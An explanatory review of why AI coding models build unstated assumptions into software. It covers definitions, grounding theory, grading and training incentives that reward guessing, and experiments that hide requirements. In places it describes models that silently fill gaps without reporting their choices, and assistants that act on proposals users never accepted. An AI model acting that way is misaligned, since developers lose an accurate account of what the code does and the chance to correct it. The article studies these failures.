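# Unstated assumptions when AI models turn designs into software: why they occur and how to detect them

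## What counts as an unstated assumption, and what it means to be grounded

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software from a request in ordinary language, a requirements document or a picture of a screen. These descriptions always leave things out, so the model has to fill the gaps, and it often does so without telling the person. A choice is an unstated assumption if the program relies on it, the request does not contain it, the model does not report it, and a different choice would have fitted the request equally well but made the program behave differently.

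The problem of unstated assumptions is older than AI. A programmer who installs a library (a package of ready-made code) rarely reads the thousands of lines inside it. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* points out that the programmer relies instead on a short description, a few function signatures and many unwritten assumptions. A single language model now makes such assumptions across more of the steps from an idea to a working program.

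### From request to running code

In a conventional software project, an analyst writes down someone's need as requirements, designers and engineers turn the requirements into a specification, programmers write code from the specification, and testers compare the code with the specification. Following the software theorist Michael Jackson, Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, distinguishes between the world and the machine. Needs and requirements belong to the world, and people describe them in the world's terms, while specifications and code belong to the machine. Somebody has to make sure that the specification is faithful to the requirements, which is hard because it takes knowledge of both the world and the machine.

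Shaw's example is a chemical reactor that Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, described forty years ago. The control software was required to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged when a fault occurred. The engineers meant process variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean values in the software, such as valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst, and the reactor overheated. No AI was involved, and the project did have a handover from engineers to programmers, so separate steps don't guarantee that anyone will catch a misreading, although they do give people a chance to.

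When a model replaces the programmers, most of those occasions disappear. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) describes the prompt as a requirements specification that the model turns straight into code, without the intermediate points at which people used to clarify and negotiate. The paper calls the risk "assumption injection". It can arise in ordinary tasks, such as one from the paper's experiment in which participants used ChatGPT to write a function that takes a day's calendar and the length of a meeting and returns possible start times. The slots had to respect "typical working hours" and avoid existing events. These requirements leave open when the working day begins, whether candidate times come every fifteen minutes or every half hour, and whether one meeting may start at the minute another ends. A colleague would ask, or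 would know from having worked in the same office. The finished function contains an answer to each of these questions, whether or not anybody raised them.

*The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) argues that by the time a developer starts typing a prompt, the substantive deliberation has already happened, mostly among engineers and mostly off the record. A detail missing from the prompt may therefore be something the team had already decided but nobody thought to include.

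The model that writes the code often writes the tests too, so the tests can miss its unstated assumptions. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observes that such tests are not independent evidence. If the model assumed the working day runs from nine to five, its tests will check for those hours. The problem also arises when the developer writes the tests. Imperial College London gives the example of an empty input that both the developer and the model forget, so the test passes while the production code stays broken.

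### Three conditions

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, a paper about a tool that makes models list their assumptions, gives the most exact definition available. Take a prompt and the code that a model produces from it. A proposition is an "implicit assumption" of that pair if it meets three conditions:

1. The prompt does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative also satisfies the prompt but would produce meaningfully different code.

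"Meaningfully different" has a definition of its own: observable behaviour differs on at least one input that the prompt does not exclude.

Wu's main example is a prompt to "implement a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token". A session token is a string that the browser sends with each later request to show that its user has logged in. A typical model answers with fewer than a dozen lines of code, in which Wu finds five assumptions.

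The code hashes (scrambles) passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can reverse by fast guessing. Bcrypt, a deliberately slow method, would also have satisfied the prompt. The token is a random identifier with no signature to prove its origin and no expiry date, so a stolen token works indefinitely. After three failed attempts, the code raises a generic exception, an error with no structured message or web status code. It keeps sessions in memory, so a restart logs everyone out. It finds a user by scanning the accounts one by one, which takes longer as the number of accounts grows.

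The failure policy combines two choices, the limit of three attempts and the exception, and the prompt specifies neither. In a later passage on errors, Wu describes the same item differently, as code that returns False on a bad password. Both versions fit the prompt, but a calling program that relies on an exception to detect failure could ignore the returned False and let the visitor in.

An obvious set of tests would check that a correct password returns a token and that a wrong one is refused. The MD5 version passes these tests, and Wu calls such code "working-but-wrong".

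One might blame all this on the size of the task, since a login system touches storage, security and the web. Wu's other example removes that excuse. The prompt supplies a list of integers and a target value, and asks the model to "find two numbers that add up to the target". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved it in seven lines. The function walks through the list once, keeps a table of the numbers it has passed, and checks at each step whether the table holds the number that would complete the sum. Wu counts four assumptions:

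- It returns the positions of the two numbers and not the numbers themselves.
- It takes for granted that exactly one pair exists, and returns the first it finds.
- It returns an empty list when no pair exists, where it could have returned a null value or raised an error.
- It spends memory on a table to save time, where it could have compared every number with every other.

The last item can affect the function's answer as well as its speed, so it isn't one of the pure speed differences that make the third condition hard to apply. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target 5, the version with the table reaches 3, finds that it has already passed 2, and returns the positions of 2 and 3. A version that compares each number in turn with all the later ones finds 1 and 4 first and returns their positions. The choice of algorithm changes the answer because the prompt doesn't specify which pair to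 return when there are several.

The account lookup in the login example is harder to defend this way. Scanning the accounts and using an index both find the same user, and only the time differs. Wu counts the lookup as an assumption, which means treating running time as behaviour. That seems right for a login page that becomes unusably slow at a million accounts. But nearly any rewrite of a program changes its timing by some microseconds, so somebody has to decide how large a difference counts.

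Even in the password example, whether a difference is observable depends on who is looking. Wu argues that MD5 and bcrypt satisfy the third condition because they give different outputs for any password. The outputs do differ, but the person logging in sees a token either way. The difference is visible to anyone who reads the stored hashes, most importantly a thief. "Observable" has to cover what operators and attackers can observe, or the definition would miss the most dangerous assumption in the example.

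### Six kinds of choice

Wu sorted the assumptions in 180 short Python tasks into six categories. The last column gives the share of tasks with at least one assumption in that category.

| Category | What the prompt leaves open | Example | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | What the code may expect of its input | The list is never empty | 86% |
| Error policy | How the code signals failure | Empty list or exception | 81% |
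| Performance | Which algorithm or data structure to use | Table or pairwise comparison | 76% |
| Data format | What shape the output takes | Positions or values | 75% |
| Persistence | Where data lives and for how long | Memory or database | 4% |
| Security | How the code protects data and access | MD5 or bcrypt | 3% |

The categories seem usable. Two developers, one of them Wu, independently labelled 111 assumptions and agreed on 88% of them. While drawing up the scheme, Wu had the most trouble separating input validation from error policy, because a line at the top of a function that rejects bad input both restricts what the caller can pass and signals failure.

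The percentages are less reliable. GPT-4o generated the lists of assumptions, and people checked them for only 30 of the 180 tasks. All the persistence and security cases come from those 30, which Wu wrote partly to include such cases. The other 150 come from two standard sets of small programming exercises that involve no storage or logins. The low figures for persistence and security therefore reflect the choice of exercises, and a team building a web shop should expect far more of both.

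### Hard cases

Suppose the model names a running total `total` when it could have used `sum_so_far`. The prompt doesn't specify a name and the code contains the choice, but the program behaves the same with either name on every input, so the variable name fails the third condition. A name that other programs depend on can meet that condition. For example, if an existing page calls a function named `login` and the model names the function `authenticate`, the page breaks.

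Many choices that a request does not support are still good ones, so counting assumptions is a poor way to count defects. A model that returns meeting times with the earliest first has made an assumption by all three conditions, but hardly anyone would complain. A gap in a prompt is not necessarily an error either. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) found that leaving out detail sometimes harmed and sometimes improved the correctness of generated code. In one programming problem, a constraint had steered the model towards the wrong algorithm, and removing the constraint improved the code.

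Conventions also differ in whether anyone could look them up. Shaw separates implicit context, which one can in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which nobody has documented and people often cannot put into words. If every file in a project stores times in UTC, a model can find the rule by reading them. But a client's expectation that a bank's website will look sober may not be recorded in any file. Wang and colleagues note that developers rely on both kinds of context when they talk to each other, drawing on code, error logs and documentation as well as tacit expectations about style and architecture.

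Suppose the code calls a function that the library does not contain. The request did not mention the function, and the program relies on it. The third condition barely holds. A real function would fit the request and behave differently, but only in that it would run, and there is no preference to consult because nobody wanted the missing function. The error is about what the library contains. This is hallucination in the usual sense, meaning output presented as fact that neither the supplied material nor the world supports. If the function had existed but the model had not checked, the code would have rested on the same kind of guess, which would have happened to be right. Shaw dislikes the word "hallucination" because it treats plain errors as quirks of a personality. Onagh and Nayebi have a more practical reason to keep the term narrow. In their experiment, failures followed what the specification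 had left implicit, a pattern that random invention would not produce.

The invented function and the choice of working hours need different remedies, and requirements engineering has long had terms for the difference. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, separates indicative statements, which describe the environment as it is without the machine or in spite of it, from optative statements, which describe the environment as people would like the machine to make it. Domain assumptions are indicative, and requirements are optative.

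A coding model can make two kinds of guess. Assumptions of fact are about the code, a library or the environment, such as whether the users table has an email column, and the model can check them by looking. Assumptions of intent are about what the person wants, such as how long a session should last. The model can settle these only by asking the person or finding a record of what they want.

The same line of code can depend on an assumption about intent in one system and an assumption about fact in another. In a new login system, the choice of hashing method is a question of intent. If the system must accept existing accounts, the choice becomes a question of fact, because the stored hashes already have a format and code that uses a different one will reject every valid password. A model that writes code from a request makes both kinds of assumptions. Imperial College London describes programming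 with AI as an inversion, in which engineers used to guess how a library behaves and the machine now guesses what the human wants, but this description omits the model's guesses about the library.

Ambiguity and underspecification, by contrast, are properties of the request, and they exist before any code does. A request is ambiguous if its wording has two or more plausible readings, as "controlled variables" had. It is underspecified if it leaves open a choice that affects behaviour, even if every word in it is clear. The two-number prompt is both, because "find two numbers" could plausibly mean their values or their positions, and nothing in the prompt covers what to return when no pair exists. An assumption arises only when a model produces code that builds in one of the possibilities. The result need not show any trace of doubt. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes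 models that commit to one wrong interpretation and give no sign that the task was underspecified.

A model can also make a choice and report it. Suppose the login code comes with a note that sessions live in memory and will not survive a restart. The choice still meets Wu's three conditions, since none of them concerns reporting, although Wu elsewhere describes implicit assumptions as choices that the model never reports to the developer. An "unstated" assumption must also go unreported, so the note makes this one a stated assumption, and the developer can object before the first restart. OpenAI wants its models to "clarify assumptions and uncertain details". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate among those in the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. Whether a note is enough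 depends on what happens to it after the model writes it.

### Two meanings of "grounded"

People who worry about guesswork often ask that a model's output be "grounded". In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five meanings of the word and criticise researchers for conflating them. Most concern how words come to have meaning at all, which matters little to someone fixing a broken login page. Two are relevant to software. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes epistemic grounding as connecting language with stored knowledge, and communicative grounding as coordinating understanding between the parties to a conversation.

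The epistemic meaning is close to everyday usage in AI engineering. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) describes grounding as linking concepts to context, which in language processing is often a knowledge base, images or discourse. For generated software, an output is grounded if one can point to support for it, such as a line of the design, a file in the project or a test result.

The communicative meaning of "grounded" comes from psychology. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts from common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know that they share. Saying something is not enough to add it to common ground. In one of the paper's transcripts, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara repeats the last words as a question, Alan confirms, and only then does she answer no. Alan's first utterance did not succeed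 in asking the question because Barbara still had to check what he had said.

Clark and Brennan divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something, and in the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. A lack of complaint is weak evidence, so people usually look for positive signs, such as a nod or an "uh huh", continued attention, or a reply that makes sense. They stop when both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. How much is enough depends on those purposes, so a payment system needs much more discussion of error handling than a throwaway script, which may need none.

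A finished program looks like a sensible next turn because it answers the request, which suggests that the model understood the request as the person meant it. But while Alan can tell within a second from Barbara's answer how she took his question, a developer would have to read the code line by line to learn that it stores sessions in memory. A one-line note saying so takes far less effort to read. It resembles what Clark and Brennan call a try marker, the rising tone a speaker uses to offer a description and invite correction. The note is still only a presentation, so if the developer never reads it, the choice has been stated without entering common ground.

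*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI assistant proposes to decline future cold sales pitches. In one version of the history the user agrees, and in the other the user moves on without responding to the proposal. The assistant's memory stores the proposal in both cases, and weeks later another pitch arrives. In either case, an assistant that declines the pitch can cite the stored proposal as the source of its action. But if the user never accepted the proposal, the assistant should ask before declining.

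The assistants often failed to ask. With one model and one memory system, the assistant carried out 26% of the proposals the user had ignored, and 53% when it was given the text of its past proposals. Labels showing whether the user had accepted each proposal helped. With them, the same model acted after acceptance and asked after silence in 34% of matched pairs of histories, up from 9%. These were constructed scenarios about personal assistants, run on the lighter and cheaper versions of current models, so the percentages do not carry over to programming, but the mechanism easily could. For example, a coding agent might write "tokens do not expire" in a planning file, the developer might scroll past it, and in the next session the agent might read its own line as part of the design.

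Conversely, a developer and a model may explicitly agree that a library returns times in UTC when it actually returns local time. Their belief is common ground, and code that relies on it reflects what both expect, but no document or test supports that code.

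## Theory: why models fill gaps instead of reporting them

When a request leaves something open, a model can ask about it, make a choice and report it, or make a choice and say nothing. Researchers have long recommended clarifying questions for ambiguous language, but *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes them as still rare in practice. The four current explanations concern the text that models learn from, the scoring of benchmarks, the people who rate answers, and the coding exercises used in training. All four could be true at once. They explain slightly different things, since the reason a model doesn't ask may not be the reason it picks one value over another.

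### Prediction of the typical case

Companies first train a model to predict the next word across a large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. The explanation from typicality assumes that pretraining makes a model favour whatever usually followed similar text, and that most gaps in a request have a usual filling. If both assumptions hold, the model will tend to produce the usual filling without having to detect that there was a choice. Wu's two-number exercise fits this explanation well. GPT-4o returned positions, as the best-known version of the exercise, on the practice site LeetCode, requires.

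The usual choice is often what the person wants, but it goes wrong when a detail of the case makes it unsuitable. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of how that happens. In its example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

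In this account a prompt activates competing pairs, each made of a cue (such as "50 metres") and a task that goes with it (choosing transport by distance). Each pair has a starting weight, given by its frequency in the training text. Under the paper's assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer over the right one are at least roughly

(weight of the tempting pair ÷ weight of the correct pair) × (how strongly the tempting pair favours its answer ÷ how strongly the correct pair favours its own)

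Suppose training text linked short distances with walking ten times as often as it linked car washes with bringing a car. If the two associations otherwise had equal influence on the answer, the model would be ten times as likely to give the wrong answer, walking, as the right one, bringing the car.

The argument depends largely on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two pairs. A model that gave the words "car wash" their due weight would answer correctly. Hu and colleagues defend the assumption for cues that rarely occurred together in training. They also show that a large enough frequency advantage can outweigh limited contrary evidence in the prompt.

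They then tested four families of models on questions designed to cause this error. On 500 everyday choices between two options, Gemini erred on 3.6%, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. In one question, a model advised giving an original receipt to a payroll office, even though the prompt included the facts that payroll only scans receipts and that a toll agency needs the original for a refund.

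Another 2,925 questions described a scientist using details that fit two similar people, except for one fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Hu and colleagues also asked about the relevant facts separately. In 61% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred on a low reasoning setting, it had answered both of these separate questions correctly, so missing knowledge cannot explain all the errors. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model got more than 3.4% of the questions wrong.

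One result counts against a simple frequency explanation. If models merely favoured what they had seen most, they should make more errors when the wrong scientist is the more famous one, but every model made fewer. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the association between a person and a particular award or institution. They may be right, but they could not count those associations because they had no access to the training text. They do not claim that frequency is the only cause, or that their error rates reflect ordinary use.

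*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of hallucination in three small models. In errors from ignorance, the model consistently failed a factual question. In errors despite knowledge, the model answered correctly when asked directly but wrongly when the prompt was set up differently. The researchers then "steered" the models by altering their internal activity as they produced an answer. Steering can only bring out a fact the model already holds. It reduced errors despite knowledge by up to 22% and errors from ignorance by less than 8%, which suggests that the distinction is real. The models were highly certain in some of their errors despite knowledge, so a check that flags low-confidence answers would miss those errors.

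For software, this distinction applies to assumptions about fact. A model might have learned the current form of a library call and still write an older, more common one. The distinction doesn't apply to assumptions about intent, such as how long a client wants a session to last, because the training text never contained that information.

Nor were the column names of a private database. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect errors on such facts. A model that could generate only valid statements could also tell valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that can't tell them apart will generate some errors. The paper proves that a pretrained model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting them, minus correction terms that are usually small. For example, if 20% of the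 birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Regular patterns such as spelling don't have this problem because the model can learn them.

But the result covers only models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looked up a few known answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle teach a model to admit when it doesn't know in a similar way, so they need a further argument to explain why models still guess after it.

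### Grading that rewards guesses

They also argue that the tests used to evaluate models reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and leaving a blank earns zero. Guessing is therefore the best choice whenever there is any chance of being right, even when the question is someone's birthday and the model has no idea of the date.

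Now let a wrong answer cost *L* points. The average score from answering becomes *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which beats zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants answers only above some confidence *t* sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% calls for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle value as 2.)

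The argument so far is arithmetic. To explain how real models behave, it also needs two empirical premises, that important benchmarks grade this way and that their scores shape the models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a model repairs a fault in a real software project. The model passes only if its repair passes the unit tests, so it gets no credit for asking for clarification.

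The premise about scores rests more on how developers are known to work. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers in effect optimise scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms. They illustrate the pressure with a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. On 4,326 factual questions, the remedy reduced wrong answers from all four leading models they tried. It also lowered accuracy, in Gemini 3 Pro's case from 71% to 61%, so a company that ranked its models by accuracy would have rejected it. With a one-point penalty for errors, the same model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

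The researchers also told the models in advance how abstaining would be scored. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, so they do respond to a stated incentive. Yet at the equivalent of 3-point and 9-point penalties, all four scored below zero without the remedy and would have done better by leaving every question blank. The exam argument alone doesn't predict this much guessing, since a model that judged its own chances well would have abstained more often. The experiment changed only instructions and scoring. A direct test of the causal claim would be to retrain a model under different marking, which nobody did.

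Even benchmarks about ambiguity can recreate the incentive to assume rather than ask. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) penalises both wrong assumptions and irrelevant questions, and notes that a fixed penalty for irrelevant questions would push models towards assuming. It therefore penalises such questions lightly at the start of a conversation and more heavily as the user reveals more.

### From exam questions to design choices

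Kalai and colleagues leave ambiguous requests out of their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Whether that answer is an error depends on what the user meant, but they define errors using only the prompt and the response.

The proof that guessing beats a blank still applies. It covers uncertainty about the grader's marking as well as about the world, so the unknown can be the working hours expected by a hidden test, which the model does not see. The calendar task described earlier left three such choices open. If a model has an 80% chance of matching the test on each, and the three are independent, it has a 51% chance of matching on all of them. Under pass-or-fail marking, it should submit its program anyway. If failure carried a 3-point penalty, submitting would score about −0.95 points on average, and asking would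 be better.

Other parts of the argument fit less well. A birthday question has one right answer, but a developer may be equally happy with meeting slots every 15 or every 30 minutes, in which case the guess carries no risk. If the developer mildly prefers one of them, "right" and "wrong" are too coarse to describe the guess.

The more serious difference is that a coding model can deliver the program together with a list of the choices it made. The list doesn't affect the program's unit test score, so pass-or-fail grading explains why a model doesn't stop to ask, but not why it doesn't report its choices. At most, such grading gives the model no incentive to report them. The omission may again come from typicality, since published code seldom lists the alternatives its programmer rejected.

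### Raters who see only one turn

After pretraining, companies collect comparisons between answers, often from human raters, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this teaches models to assume what the user meant instead of asking. Raters usually see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next turn only. A clarifying question helps one turn later, when the model uses the reply. A rater comparing the question with a finished answer sees the delay but not the improvement, and may prefer what the paper calls "complete but presumptuous answers".

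The paper presents this as speculation. To test the remedy, it labelled questions by what happened after a simulated user replied. Three small models trained on those labels scored 4–5% better than models trained on ordinary labels on F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. This shows that looking one turn ahead produces better training data, but not what human raters do, because the labels came from simulated users.

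*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found that in one preference dataset used to train models, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, against 18.35% of the rejected ones. The dataset is synthetic, so it is better evidence of what models learn from than of human taste. In models trained on real human feedback, the paper found that the combined rate of follow-up questions, acknowledgements and clarifications fell by 7.0% on average with one training method and by 12.1% with another. The evidence on clarifying questions alone is weaker. In the paper's own training run, they made up 0.47% of the model's messages before preference training and 0.93% after, with error margins almost as large as the percentages themselves.

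An experiment with 180 participants suggests that people don't generally dislike being asked questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave half of the participants an assistant that asked two questions before recommending, for example, a smart lock or a flat. The other half got an assistant that answered at once. Those who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they judged the assistant after seeing the tailored answer, which Zhang and colleagues say raters don't get to see, so the result doesn't contradict the one-turn explanation.

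Ratings can also mislead about what people want. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and programs trained to imitate their ratings inherit the bias. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings aren't genuine preferences, because people often form an opinion on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A model learns from careless ratings as readily as from considered ones, so its tendency to give complete answers is poor evidence that its users prefer them.

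### Coding practice with nobody to answer

The last explanation applies the exam argument to training itself:

1. During training, the model earns a reward when its program passes the tests.
2. Nobody is there to answer a question, and the reward ignores any notes about assumptions.
3. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

If all three hold, an attempt that guesses and finishes will sometimes earn a reward, while one that stops to ask never will. This pressure would be more direct than that of a benchmark, because the training score changes the model without a company having to choose between versions. The guesses should also drift towards the habits of whoever wrote the training tests, since guesses that matched those habits passed.

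Companies publish few details of how they train their coding models, so the evidence is indirect. The scoring of SWE-bench shows that a standard coding benchmark works this way, but not that training does. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) describes reasoning models as passive solvers and trains them to ask by adding a separate reward for efficient and helpful questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. This would fit with training having taught them to work problems out alone, although longer reasoning might also lead a model to settle on one interpretation.

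But reasoning training does not push every model towards silence. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests models on a factual benchmark and deducts points for each question they ask. The reasoning model K2-Think V2 often reached the right answer but scored far below zero, largely because it took too many turns. GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning mode, came close to the best possible score. None of these experiments involved writing software, the task the explanation is meant to cover.

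### Why theory cannot rank the causes

A model might build a login system that keeps its sessions in memory and not mention it. Every explanation predicts this code: in-memory storage is common in short examples, a quick test would pass, a rater would see a finished answer, and a training environment would have had nobody to ask.

These explanations imply different remedies. If models stay silent only because they are rewarded for it, telling them to ask should fix most of the problem. *Grounding Gaps* tested such an instruction with ChatGPT-3.5 in simulated emotional-support conversations. The rate of clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.16% of messages, but the model's questions coincided with those of human supporters no more often than chance. That old model apparently could not tell where a question was needed, which incentives alone would not explain. The four newer models abstained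 more when told the stakes, but still too little, which suggests a similar mixture of causes. How much each cause contributes remains unknown. Measuring this would require training copies of one model that differ in a single cause, and the closest studies described here used small models and factual questions.

We can use the grading argument to work out what a model should do at a given confidence, but not how many requests contain a gap or how often the usual way of filling it is wrong. Those rates have to come from experiments that remove requirements from a task and from records of real work.

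### When assuming is reasonable

A model that asked about every gap would be too tedious to work with, so it must sometimes act without asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) traces the choice between asking and acting to work in 2000 by Paek and Horvitz, who treated it as a decision under uncertainty, to be settled by comparing the expected results of each.

Suppose a model's wrong guess takes a developer 60 minutes to fix and a question takes 5 minutes to answer. If the guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, guessing leads to 12 minutes of rework on average, so it is better to ask. If the chance is 5%, the average is 3 minutes, so it is better to proceed and state the assumption. The two options take the same time on average when the chance is 5/60, or about 8%.

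The exam rule applies here with minutes in place of points. Compared with asking, a right guess saves 5 minutes and a wrong one loses 55, which is 11 times as much. Guessing therefore breaks even at a confidence of *t* = 11/12, where *t*/(1 − *t*) equals 11. A benchmark meant to teach this trade-off would have to deduct 11 points for a wrong guess, but most deduct nothing.

The calculation assumes that the user's answer removes the uncertainty. If a vague answer only reduces the chance of error from 20% to 10%, the question saves an expected 6 minutes and takes 5, so it is hardly worth the interruption. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a rule that covers such cases. The model should ask only if the expected result after hearing the answer, minus the burden of the exchange, is better than the expected result of acting now, which includes the chance that the user will correct the model afterwards.

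Their program, REVOIR, has a language model list what the user might want, weigh the possibilities, and simulate the user's replies to each question it could ask. In household planning tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, asking a question often brought no benefit.

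Reporting an assumption makes a wrong guess quicker to correct. Say a note takes half a minute to read and lets the developer fix a wrong guess in 10 minutes instead of 60. Even with a 20% chance of error, guessing with a note takes 2.5 minutes on average, half as long as asking a question. But if the developer reads only half of such notes carefully enough to catch the error, the average rises to 7.5 minutes, and asking is better. For assumptions about facts, checking is usually clearly better than guessing. If opening a file takes the equivalent of six seconds, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a 60-minute mistake exceeds about 0.2%.

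This depends on the model's estimate of its own risk of guessing wrong. If the true risk is 20% and the model estimates 5%, it will go ahead without asking, and the developer will lose 7 more minutes on average than if it had asked. The four models in the exam experiment were overconfident, which suggests that this mistake is common.

Questions also have a less visible drawback. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time reviewing its response and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement they had been given. For example, a developer who has just told a model how long sessions should last may look less closely at how it stores passwords.

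## Experiments that leave requirements out of the task

To find out how often models fill a gap wrongly, researchers can make the gap themselves. They take a complete task whose intended behaviour they know, and then:

1. remove a requirement from the description, or blur it;
2. give the model what is left and let it build without asking;
3. test the program against the requirements that remain;
4. run hidden tests for the missing requirement.

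A program that passes the third step and fails the fourth matches the description but doesn't do what the person who wrote it wanted. The model has to guess what is missing because it can't ask questions here, whereas some benchmarks that also start from an incomplete request, such as *SWE-Clar* (2026), let it question a simulated client.

### Passing the stated test and failing the hidden one

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) applied this design to 49 exercises from HumanEval+, a public collection of short Python problems. For each exercise, they wrote a full description, removed some of its requirements, and wrote hidden tests for the removed requirements. One further test, the stated test, checked the requirements that remained in the shortened description.

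In one exercise, the full description requires a function to return the unique values in a list, sorted in ascending order. The shortened description leaves out the sorting requirement. The list in the stated test is already in order, so a function can pass without sorting. The hidden test uses the list −2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3, for which the correct output is −2, 0, 3, 5. A function that keeps the numbers in order of first appearance returns −2, 0, 5, 3 and fails.

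Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions per exercise. The paper defines an "intent violation rate" for each exercise:

solutions that pass the stated test but fail at least one hidden test ÷ solutions that pass the stated test

If all five solutions pass the stated test and two of them fail a hidden test, the rate for that exercise is 40%. A model's overall rate is the average over the exercises in which at least one of its solutions passed the stated test. There were 47 such exercises for Sonnet 4.6 and 46 for GPT-4.1.

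Sonnet 4.6's solutions passed the stated test 94.3% of the time, but their violation rate was 54.5%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 92.7% and 63.5%. Because there were so few exercises, the uncertainty ranges for the violation rates (40.4–68.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and 50.0–76.5% for GPT-4.1) are too wide to rank the two models.

Within each exercise, the results behind these averages were almost all-or-nothing. In 25 exercises, every passing solution from Sonnet 4.6 broke a hidden requirement, in 20 none did, and only two exercises had mixed results. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding numbers were 27, 15 and 4. Each model got about half of the exercises wrong nearly every time, so comparing repeated answers from one model might miss the gap.

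Two exercises left out the same requirement, that the output be in ascending order, and had opposite results. In the prime-factor exercise, all ten solutions passed the hidden test for order. The usual method divides by 2, then 3, and so on upwards, so it produces the factors in order without sorting them. Removing duplicates does not sort the elements, and in that exercise every solution that passed the stated test for unique elements failed the hidden one. Passing a hidden test is therefore weak evidence that the model worked out what the author wanted, because the usual algorithm may happen to meet the requirement.

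Haing and colleagues checked their own tests and found faults in 11 of the 49 exercises, including stated tests that gave away a hidden requirement. After they corrected these, the standard solution to each exercise passed every test. This shows that the tests can be passed, but not that someone who has read only the shortened description could pass them.

### Could anyone have inferred the requirement?

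Failures on some exercises should not count as unstated assumptions. One exercise is to write a function that swaps the case of each letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The full description adds that a string without letters should be reversed, so the hidden test checks that "1234" becomes "4321". All ten solutions failed. Nothing in the shortened description suggests this rule, and a programmer who reversed the string would seem to have ignored the instruction to leave other characters alone. Reversal therefore hardly meets Wu's third condition, that the alternative must also satisfy the prompt.

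Another exercise is to return a sorted copy of a list, with the direction left unstated. In the full version, the order is ascending if the first and last numbers have an odd sum and descending if the sum is even. A model that asked whether to sort up or down would have learned this rule, but no model could have guessed it. The exercise on unique elements is a better test of assumptions, because sorted order and original order are both common and another program could depend on either.

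Results for individual exercises suggest that the descriptions explain much of the overall rate. In 25 exercises, Sonnet 4.6 broke a hidden requirement on every attempt, and GPT-4.1 did the same in all 25. Such close agreement between models from two companies means that either the descriptions gave too little information or both models had learned the same defaults.

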